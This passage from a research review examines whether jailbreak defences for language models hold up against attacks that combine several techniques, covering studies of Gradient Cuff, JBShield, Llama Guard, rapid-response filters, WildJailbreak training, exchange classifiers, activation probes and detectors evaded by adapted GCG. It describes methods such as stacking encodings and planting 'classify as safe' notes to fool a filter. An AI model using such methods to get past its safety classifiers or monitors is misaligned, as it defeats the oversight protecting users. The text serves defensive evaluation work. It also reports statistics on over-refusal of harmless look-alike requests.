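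Without any defence, combining attacks helped in some cases but not others. Llama Guard 2 and a Mistral model trained for SorryBench both judged the answers, and the researchers trusted the Mistral model more because Llama Guard had missed many harmful answers. By the Mistral model's ratings, adding GCG to PAIR raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 58.4% to 91.6% but lowered it on Llama 2 from 31.4% to 24.2%. Adding GCG to WordGame changed the rate by less than two percentage points on every model tested.

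The researchers then tested two defences, using the code and thresholds that the defences' developers had published. Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly, and flags prompts where the change is unusually sharp. JBShield compares the model's activations with directions associated with harmful content and with known jailbreaks. If it detects an attack, it strengthens the harm signal in those activations and weakens the jailbreak signal.

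Both defences blocked every attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3, including the hybrids, but the results for Vicuna were different. The table's figures for runs without a defence come from the Mistral judge. Ahmed and colleagues do not state which judge scored the defended runs.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | No defence | JBShield | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 75.8% | 0.04% | 0% |
| PAIR with GCG | 87.4% | 37% | 58% |
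| WordGame | 83.2% | 0% | 0% |
| WordGame with GCG | 84.0% | 0% | 57% |

(The figure of 0.04% is odd, since one success in 850 requests would be 0.12%. It may be a misprint for 4%, which would still be far below 37%.)

In three of the four comparisons, a defence that had stopped an attack almost completely failed much more often once a second technique was added, as the coverage argument predicts. Adding GCG to WordGame barely changed how often the attack succeeded on the undefended model, so the added string seems to have helped specifically against Gradient Cuff.

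One hybrid never got past JBShield, and neither got past either defence on the two Llama models, so the abstract's claim that both hybrids reliably got past both defences is too strong.

Ahmed and colleagues also report no control results for GCG alone, with or without the defences. If GCG's optimised string could defeat Gradient Cuff on Vicuna by itself, combining it with another technique contributed nothing to the hybrids' success there. The PAIR prompts also came from different sources. The undefended baseline used ready-made prompts from JBShield's developers, while the researchers produced the hybrid prompts themselves. If the defended test of PAIR alone used the same ready-made prompts, JBShield may have faced familiar prompts in that test and new ones in the hybrid test.

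The researchers' explanation for the Gradient Cuff result is incomplete too. They suggest that the model starts its answer by playing the word game, so the defence estimates a lower chance of refusal than it would for an ordinary GCG attack. But a model attacked with WordGame alone would also play the game, and Gradient Cuff blocked that attack every time.

Gradient Cuff looks for a general sign of jailbreaking, so it is not really a patch either. JBShield is closer to a patch because its jailbreak directions depend on known attacks. It stopped one of the two hybrids.

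### What the Llama Guard models flagged

In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They applied 912 sets of tactics, most containing several, to 125 plain requests about cyberattacks, and used Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, to label the plain and the composed prompts as safe or unsafe. The number of "safe" verdicts rose in most categories of cyberattack, which they interpret as evidence that composition can mask harmful intent.

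Raw counts are comparable only if the totals match. They do in the three categories below, so the counts can be turned into percentages.

| Category | Prompts of each kind | Plain prompts labelled safe | Composed prompts labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor implantation | 922 | 8 (0.9%) | 445 (48.3%) |
| Data exfiltration | 2,760 | 8 (0.3%) | 1,212 (43.9%) |
| Denial of service | 3,654 | 1,681 (46.0%) | 1,918 (52.5%) |

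Although the totals are equal, the plain prompts vary much less than the disguised ones. The researchers counted each plain request once for every set of tactics they applied to it, so 912 of the 922 plain prompts in the first row are the same request. The second row has about three distinct plain requests and the third about four. The table therefore shows how the filter treated many disguised versions of about eight requests, and another eight might give quite different figures.

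Some of the "safe" verdicts may also be correct, because rewriting can remove the harmful content along with the harmful wording. The researchers scored the composed prompts on how well they kept their original meaning without looking openly harmful, and only 24,220 of the 114,912 scored high enough to use for training an attack generator.

The baseline is the more serious problem for the coverage argument. Hossain and colleagues compared prompts that combined tactics only with bare requests, not with prompts that used one tactic. Llama Guard 3 accepted many disguised requests, but a single tactic might have disguised them just as well.

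The two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2, also from Meta, showed the opposite pattern. These filters look for signs that a prompt is trying to manipulate a model.

| Filter | Plain prompts flagged | Composed prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 36,929 (32.1%) | 70,826 (61.6%) |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 2,102 (1.8%) | 68,992 (60.0%) |

The difference probably comes from what the filters detect. A false pretext makes a harmful request look more innocent to a content filter, but it also adds wording that a manipulation filter can recognise. Adding a technique can therefore hide an attack from one defence while exposing it to another. About 40% of the composed prompts still got past each version of Prompt Guard.

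### Adapting a filter from one example

The strongest evidence for patching comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They accept that some jailbreaks will get through and ask how quickly a provider can block a new one after seeing it. In their method, a language model imitates a successful attack for other harmful requests, making about 1,000 attempts per type of attack. The researchers then train an input filter on these imitations and on ordinary, harmless queries.

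One study tested six types of attack on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all behind the filter Llama Guard 2. For each type, it left a variant out of the filter's training data.

| Attack the filter learned from | Variant kept for testing | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters | Adds techniques |
| Skeleton Key, which asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also prescribes an agreeable opening | Adds a technique |
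| Crescendo | Also encodes the user's messages | Adds a technique |
| ReNeLLM, which hides the request in a table or program to complete | Uses a paragraph to complete | Replaces a component |
| Two simple ciphers | Uses Morse code | Replaces a component |
| Many invented exchanges | Uses more exchanges | Increases the amount |

The first three variants test the assumption almost directly by adding something to an attack that the filter has learned to recognise. The additions were not entirely new to the filter, because it had also learned from ciphers and from ReNeLLM, which uses translation and misspelling. This makes the test more relevant, since the coverage argument concerns a developer who has patched each family of attacks and then faces them in combination.

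After seeing one example of each attack, the best filter reduced the success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the six original types, but by 93.6% on the variants. A patch can evidently generalise well beyond its examples. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, judged which attacks had succeeded.

The 93.6% is an average over all six variants, only three of which add a technique, but it still limits how badly the filter can have done on those three. If each variant counts equally and every remaining success came from the three combinations, their average success rate after the patch was about 13% of the average for all six variants before it. This would be less impressive if the combinations had rarely worked before the patch.

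When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks of all kinds succeeded about 12% of the time. Training with the imitations reduced this to about 1.3%, even though the model that wrote them often failed to reproduce the attack accurately. In another version of the defence, a language model wrote text patterns to match the known jailbreaks. These patterns worked almost as well against the original attacks but lost much more of their effectiveness against the variants. So the assumption behind the coverage argument can hold for one patch and fail for another, even if both start from the same example.

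In the experiment, an added technique also defeated a filter. Before any patching, Llama Guard 2 blocked every ordinary prompt made of invented exchanges. To get past it, Peng and colleagues added a note to each exchange telling the filter to classify the message as safe. The filter is also a language model, and it followed the instruction.

The best patch hardly increased refusals of harmless queries, in contrast to Claude's refusals of role-play. This is partly because the researchers set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been on the training data. The harmless queries also came from real conversations from which others had removed inappropriate content, so they probably included few requests that resemble jailbreaks, such as asking for a scene for a crime novel. A broad patch is most likely to block such requests by mistake.

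### What patches cost the attacker

An imperfect patch can still force an attacker to make many more attempts. Suppose an attack works on 10% of attempts and a patch reduces this by 93.6%, to 0.64%. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 7 of them for an even chance of success before the patch and 108 after it. A provider that watches for repeated suspicious messages has far more opportunity to notice an attacker who makes 108 attempts.

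Patches also reduce the number of techniques worth combining. Twelve techniques form 66 pairs if order does not matter. If filters can recognise six of them even when they are combined with others, 15 pairs remain. Bugnot and colleagues found in tests that most arbitrary pairs achieve little, so few of the 15 may be useful. However, the attacker needs only one pair that works, and can form new pairs with any technique the developer has not yet seen.

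Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the prompt until it got past the patched filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the patches work may find ways to exploit them.

Rapid response also requires the provider to discover the jailbreak. The experiment assumes that the provider can identify harmful answers after sending them, but by then the first attackers have what they asked for. Peng and colleagues note that this delay is more tolerable when misuse requires many exchanges over a long period, because a patch can interrupt it. The patch comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm.

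## Defences that cover combinations

A patch against one jailbreak technique may miss it once another is mixed in. Developers can instead train models on combinations of techniques from the start, or judge what an exchange contains rather than how the attacker disguised it.

### Training on combined attacks

The WildTeaming project mixes tactics from chat logs to attack models, and it used the same method to produce training data. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes the resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, which pairs about 262,000 prompts with the answers a model should learn to give.

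| Kind of prompt | Number | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Plain harmless request | 50,050 | Help |
| Harmful request with tactics added | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Harmless request with tactics added | 78,706 | Help |

A language model rewrote each disguised harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics, so all of these examples are combinations. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones. A plain one may ask how to "eliminate the risk" of bacteria in raw sushi, and a disguised one may ask an innocent question but use code words and tell the model to ignore its earlier rules. Because the same tactics occur in harmful and harmless prompts, a model trained on them can't learn to refuse simply because a tactic is present.

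The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 300,000 ordinary examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each of its four kinds. They also trained versions that left out some of these kinds. The first three result columns show attack success rates, and the last shows how many disguised harmless requests the model refused.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | New WildJailbreak attacks | "Do Anything Now" prompts | Harmless look-alikes refused |
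|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Training on plain requests gave little protection against disguised ones. Training only on harmful prompts stopped nearly all the new WildJailbreak attacks, but the model also refused 136 of the 250 disguised harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise as a reason to refuse.

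The look-alikes may also have made the defence more general. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which came from another collection, succeeded 36.7% of the time without the look-alikes and 14.0% with them. A model that has learned to refuse one style of disguise may fail on another, whereas training on look-alikes pushes it to attend to the request. But the version without look-alikes presumably also had less safety data, which could explain part of the difference.

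The training did little harm to general ability. Compared with the model that had no safety data, the full version's score fell from 75.9% to 74.6% on one test of instruction-following and rose from 5.84 to 6.29 on a test of conversation. The training needed a lot of data. Adding 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but in a smaller experiment it took up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 ordinary examples, to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time.

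The 1.7% figure is encouraging mainly for new mixtures of familiar tactics, because the test attacks came from the same method as the training data. The researchers also didn't train a version on prompts with one tactic each, so the experiment can't show whether training on mixtures was necessary. The attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody revised them after the model refused.

### Reading the request and the answer together

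A filter can judge an exchange by the information it would give the attacker, whatever techniques the attacker uses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from written rules about content, which allow explanations of household chemicals, for example, but forbid instructions for purifying restricted ones. They restyled training examples with both single jailbreak techniques and combinations, so that the filter would depend less on how an attacker presents the content.

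The system's output filter checked the answer continuously and could stop it partway through. The improved version increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Filters that check the input and output separately cannot settle cases where the harm depends on how the two texts relate. For example, a message might contain a glossary of code words that includes "flour", and the answer might tell the user to weigh the flour and then dry it.

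| Meaning of "flour" in the request | Answer | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Flour | Weigh the flour, then dry it | No |
| A restricted chemical | Weigh the flour, then dry it | Yes |

An output filter receives the same words whether the request came from a baker or an attacker, so it must block both or allow both. An input filter receives the attacker's glossary, but the attacker can turn the definitions into riddles or scatter them through a long document. An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together, can connect each definition with the instructions that use it.

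The model's answer can also expose a request that the input filter missed. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a harmful question across harmless program code and have the model put it back together. When the model began to answer, it often reassembled the pieces in a form resembling the ciphers that input classifiers had learned to block. The researchers therefore gave their ordinary input classifier the answer as well as the input, which required no new training method.

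The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for the researchers' version of the older design, though it needed about 50% more computation. Its protection is limited to the subjects its rules cover. In these tests, those were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would stop combination attacks that seek help with other subjects, such as fraud.

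### When the filter understands less than the model

Even an exchange classifier fails if it cannot interpret the exchange, just as a filter fails on Base64 text it cannot decode. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Stacking encodings can widen the gap between what the target model can decode and what the filter can, although each added layer also makes some of the attacker's attempts fail. Suppose the target decodes any one layer correctly 95% of the time and the filter does so 70% of the time. With three independent layers, the target correctly decodes 0.95³ ≈ 86% of messages and the filter 0.70³ ≈ 34%.

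Developers have a financial reason to use a filter less capable than the model it protects, because the filter has to process a large amount of harmless traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 protected the much more capable Claude Opus 4. Such a pairing can leave a gap in ability like the one between Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in reading ciphers.

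A filter can sometimes block an encoded message without decoding it, by treating unreadable text as suspicious. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. But a strict rule against unreadable text would also block harmless work, such as a programmer pasting encoded data into a chat, and it would miss a disguise that reads like ordinary prose.

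Another option is to use what the target model has already worked out. A linear probe takes the model's activations and computes

score = σ(w · a + b),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. If the target has decoded a request, its activations may carry the decoded meaning, and the probe can use that without decoding anything itself. This would help to close the gap in understanding, although Cunningham and colleagues did not test the probe separately on ciphers that a small classifier cannot read.

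In a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers had sought weapons information, a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as a separate classifier built from Haiku 4.5. Combining their scores worked better than using either alone, probably because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The probe adds almost no computation, since the model produces the activations anyway, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

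In the final system, the probe is a lightweight first check that passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier. Anthropic ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of that traffic.

### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

Both papers focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker does not have to rewrite the jailbreak for each request. Sharma and colleagues consider these the most dangerous kind because a non-expert would need help with many steps and could not check the answers.

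In their first large test, 405 participants could earn up to $15,000 by getting the model to answer ten questions about weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. This early system refused far more harmless requests than later versions, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

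Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests with eight questions. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
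| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Small and large exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail |

The table includes only the hours that successful attackers reported spending themselves, so it leaves out everyone who failed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the last system, while the person who found the one serious vulnerability spent 30.

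The last row is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the new system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 queries would still uncover only about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of uncovering one or none. They would uncover about 1.1 attacks that answered all eight questions, with about a one-in-three chance of uncovering none. These calculations are rough because they treat queries as independent and ignore the changes the researchers made to the questions and payments between tests.

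The result also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but expert attackers outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools, but they don't say how many hours it took. The machine-optimised attack in Zhu and colleagues' collection also got past Anthropic's deployed classifier nearly every time.

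On this evidence, a successful participant needed tens of hours against the older design and 100 hours against the first exchange classifier. Experts with automated tools could also break a later exchange classifier. The hour figures date from January 2026 or earlier and cover one company's safeguards in one subject area. They do not apply to models or topics without comparable filters.

### Following a prompt through the model's layers

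The probe still needs examples of harmful exchanges to learn from. A detector that learns only what normal processing looks like could, in principle, catch a combination unlike any known jailbreak. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one trained without jailbreaks.

They begin with 800 harmless prompts and 800 plain harmful ones as reference points. When a new prompt arrives, the detector takes the activations of its last token at each layer and sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are. It then records

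r(ℓ) = the position of the nearest harmless prompt in the ordering at layer ℓ.

If the two closest reference prompts are harmful and the third is harmless, r(ℓ) is 3. In practice, the detector averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts. Doing this at every layer gives a list of numbers, which the researchers call a trajectory.

An ordinary prompt should stay near the harmless references, so its numbers remain low in every layer. Zhang and colleagues found that a jailbreak tends to lie close to the harmful references in some layers and move towards the harmless ones in later layers, which is consistent with a model that is about to comply. An anomaly detector fitted only to the trajectories of harmless prompts flags prompts whose trajectories look unusual.

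Chua and colleagues found that different jailbreak techniques leave different patterns in a model's activations. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics suits combinations of techniques because it does not depend on detecting any one of these patterns.

The researchers tested ten types of attack on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector averaged 0.94, ranged from 0.835 to 0.990, and was the best of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 tests. Several of the attacks combine techniques, but the researchers did not compare any of these attacks with the individual techniques in it.

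Some of the harmful reference prompts came from the same public collection as the requests in the attacks, which might have made detection easier. This probably isn't the main reason for the good results, because on Llama 2 a reference set with harmful prompts from another collection worked about as well on average.

The larger problem is false alarms. The table shows how many GCG attacks, which use machine-optimised strings, the detector caught at different settings.

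| Harmless prompts flagged | GCG attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 95% |

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 of these attacks. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector catches 93 attacks and flags 50,000 harmless requests. At 0.1%, it flags only 1,000 harmless requests but catches just 19 attacks. Anthropic's production system refused an even smaller share of traffic. The detector may therefore be more useful for choosing which exchanges to examine further than for blocking them.

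The new detector did better on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. When set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it flagged 2% of these, while SelfDefend, which uses another language model as the judge, flagged 55%. The comparison favoured the new detector, because 200 of its reference prompts came from the same benchmark as the test. When the researchers gave the other detectors similar examples, those detectors raised fewer false alarms, but most also caught fewer attacks.

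Zhang and colleagues then let the attacker adapt. They assumed full access to the model and the detector, and optimised the GCG string both to make the model comply and to avoid detection. These are the shares of attacks detected on Llama 2:

| Detector | Ordinary GCG | GCG adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% |
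| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 95% | 76% |

The four older detectors apply a fixed test to the model's activations or gradients, and an optimiser can work directly against that test. The newer detector uses ranks, which change in jumps and so give the optimiser no smooth slope to follow. The researchers therefore had to use a substitute goal of moving the activations closer to the harmless references and away from the harmful ones. A better substitute, or a search that needs no slope, might evade the detector more often. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might find a way to keep the activations near those of harmless prompts throughout.

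An estimated 17% of the adapted attacks on Llama 2 both worked and escaped detection. This figure is the 72% that worked multiplied by the 24% that escaped, which assumes that an attack's success is unrelated to whether it escapes detection. If every attack that escaped also worked, the figure would be 24%.

### Giving a detector a list of techniques

Another approach is to give the detector a broad list of techniques to recognise, instead of a separate patch for each one. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this on successful jailbreaks from their student contest. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak, both with and without their classification of techniques in the instructions.

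GPT-5 recognised 60 of the 91 attempts (65.9%) without the list and 71 (78.0%) with it. The list helped in 13 cases and hurt in 2, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 missed 18 attempts both times.

The false alarm rate is unknown, because the test contained no harmless conversations. A detector that labelled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%, and the list may have just made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues consider blocking a harmless prompt less serious than missing an attack. But on a service where almost all traffic is harmless, even a low false alarm rate affects many more people than the attacks do.

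In a second test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each conversation. It found on average 22% of the technique families that human annotators had marked, and 26% when given the list. It recognised most of the attempts despite being poor at naming techniques, so a model evidently does not need to identify every component of a combination to notice that something is wrong.

The researchers had also refined the list with observations from the same contest, so it probably fitted these conversations better than it would fit new attacks. They call the experiment preliminary and note that their data set is too small to train a dedicated detector.

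### Testing a defence on combinations

None of these experiments fully tests whether a defence covers combinations. That requires keeping some mixtures out of the training data. With twelve techniques, for example, a developer could set two aside completely, then train on each of the other ten alone and on 30 of their 45 pairs. The remaining 15 pairs would test new mixtures of familiar techniques. Another 21 pairs include at least one of the techniques set aside, and these would test attacks that contain something new. WildJailbreak's test attacks are closest to the 15 pairs.

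The test should also try each component alone against the same defence. If the defence stops 95% of attacks that use either component alone but only 60% of those that combine them, the combination has exposed a weakness. But if one component alone also gets the rate down to 60%, the weakness doesn't depend on the combination. The attacks should also work on the unprotected model, since blocking a prompt that would have failed anyway is not evidence that the defence works. An attempt should count as a success only if it both gets past the defence and produces a useful answer, which avoids the kind of assumption behind the 17% estimate.

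Tests of a defence also need harmless requests in the same disguises as harmful ones. The WildJailbreak model trained with harmless look-alikes of jailbreaks refused 8.8% of plain harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the one trained without them refused 10.0%. On disguised harmless requests, the rates were 1.6% and 54.4%. A test with only plain harmless requests would have missed almost all of this difference. A low refusal rate in ordinary traffic could also hide it if few users write prompts that look like jailbreaks.

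Attacks used to test a defence have to match what it examines. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak guardrails, groups them by whether they check individual tokens, whole prompts or answers, or entire conversations. A defence may recognise a persona and a code word in one message but miss them when they arrive three turns apart, so tests should present the same components both together and spread over several turns.

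Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks is only a starting point. HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks but only 4% of adapted ones, so the first figure alone would have been misleading. A test of a chat service should at least let the attacker read refusals and revise the mix of techniques. In a stricter test, the attacker would also know how the defence works.

Whether a defence appears to hold can depend on how many queries the attacker is allowed. If 17% of adapted attacks get through, five independent ones would succeed at least once about 61% of the time. An evaluation should therefore report success after one attempt, ten attempts, a hundred and so on, and state whether the provider would have banned the attacker by then. Cunningham and colleagues report both queries and hours, which is more informative than a single percentage. The attackers' skill and tools also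 matter, since experts with automated tools broke a system after 569,000 queries from the bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak.
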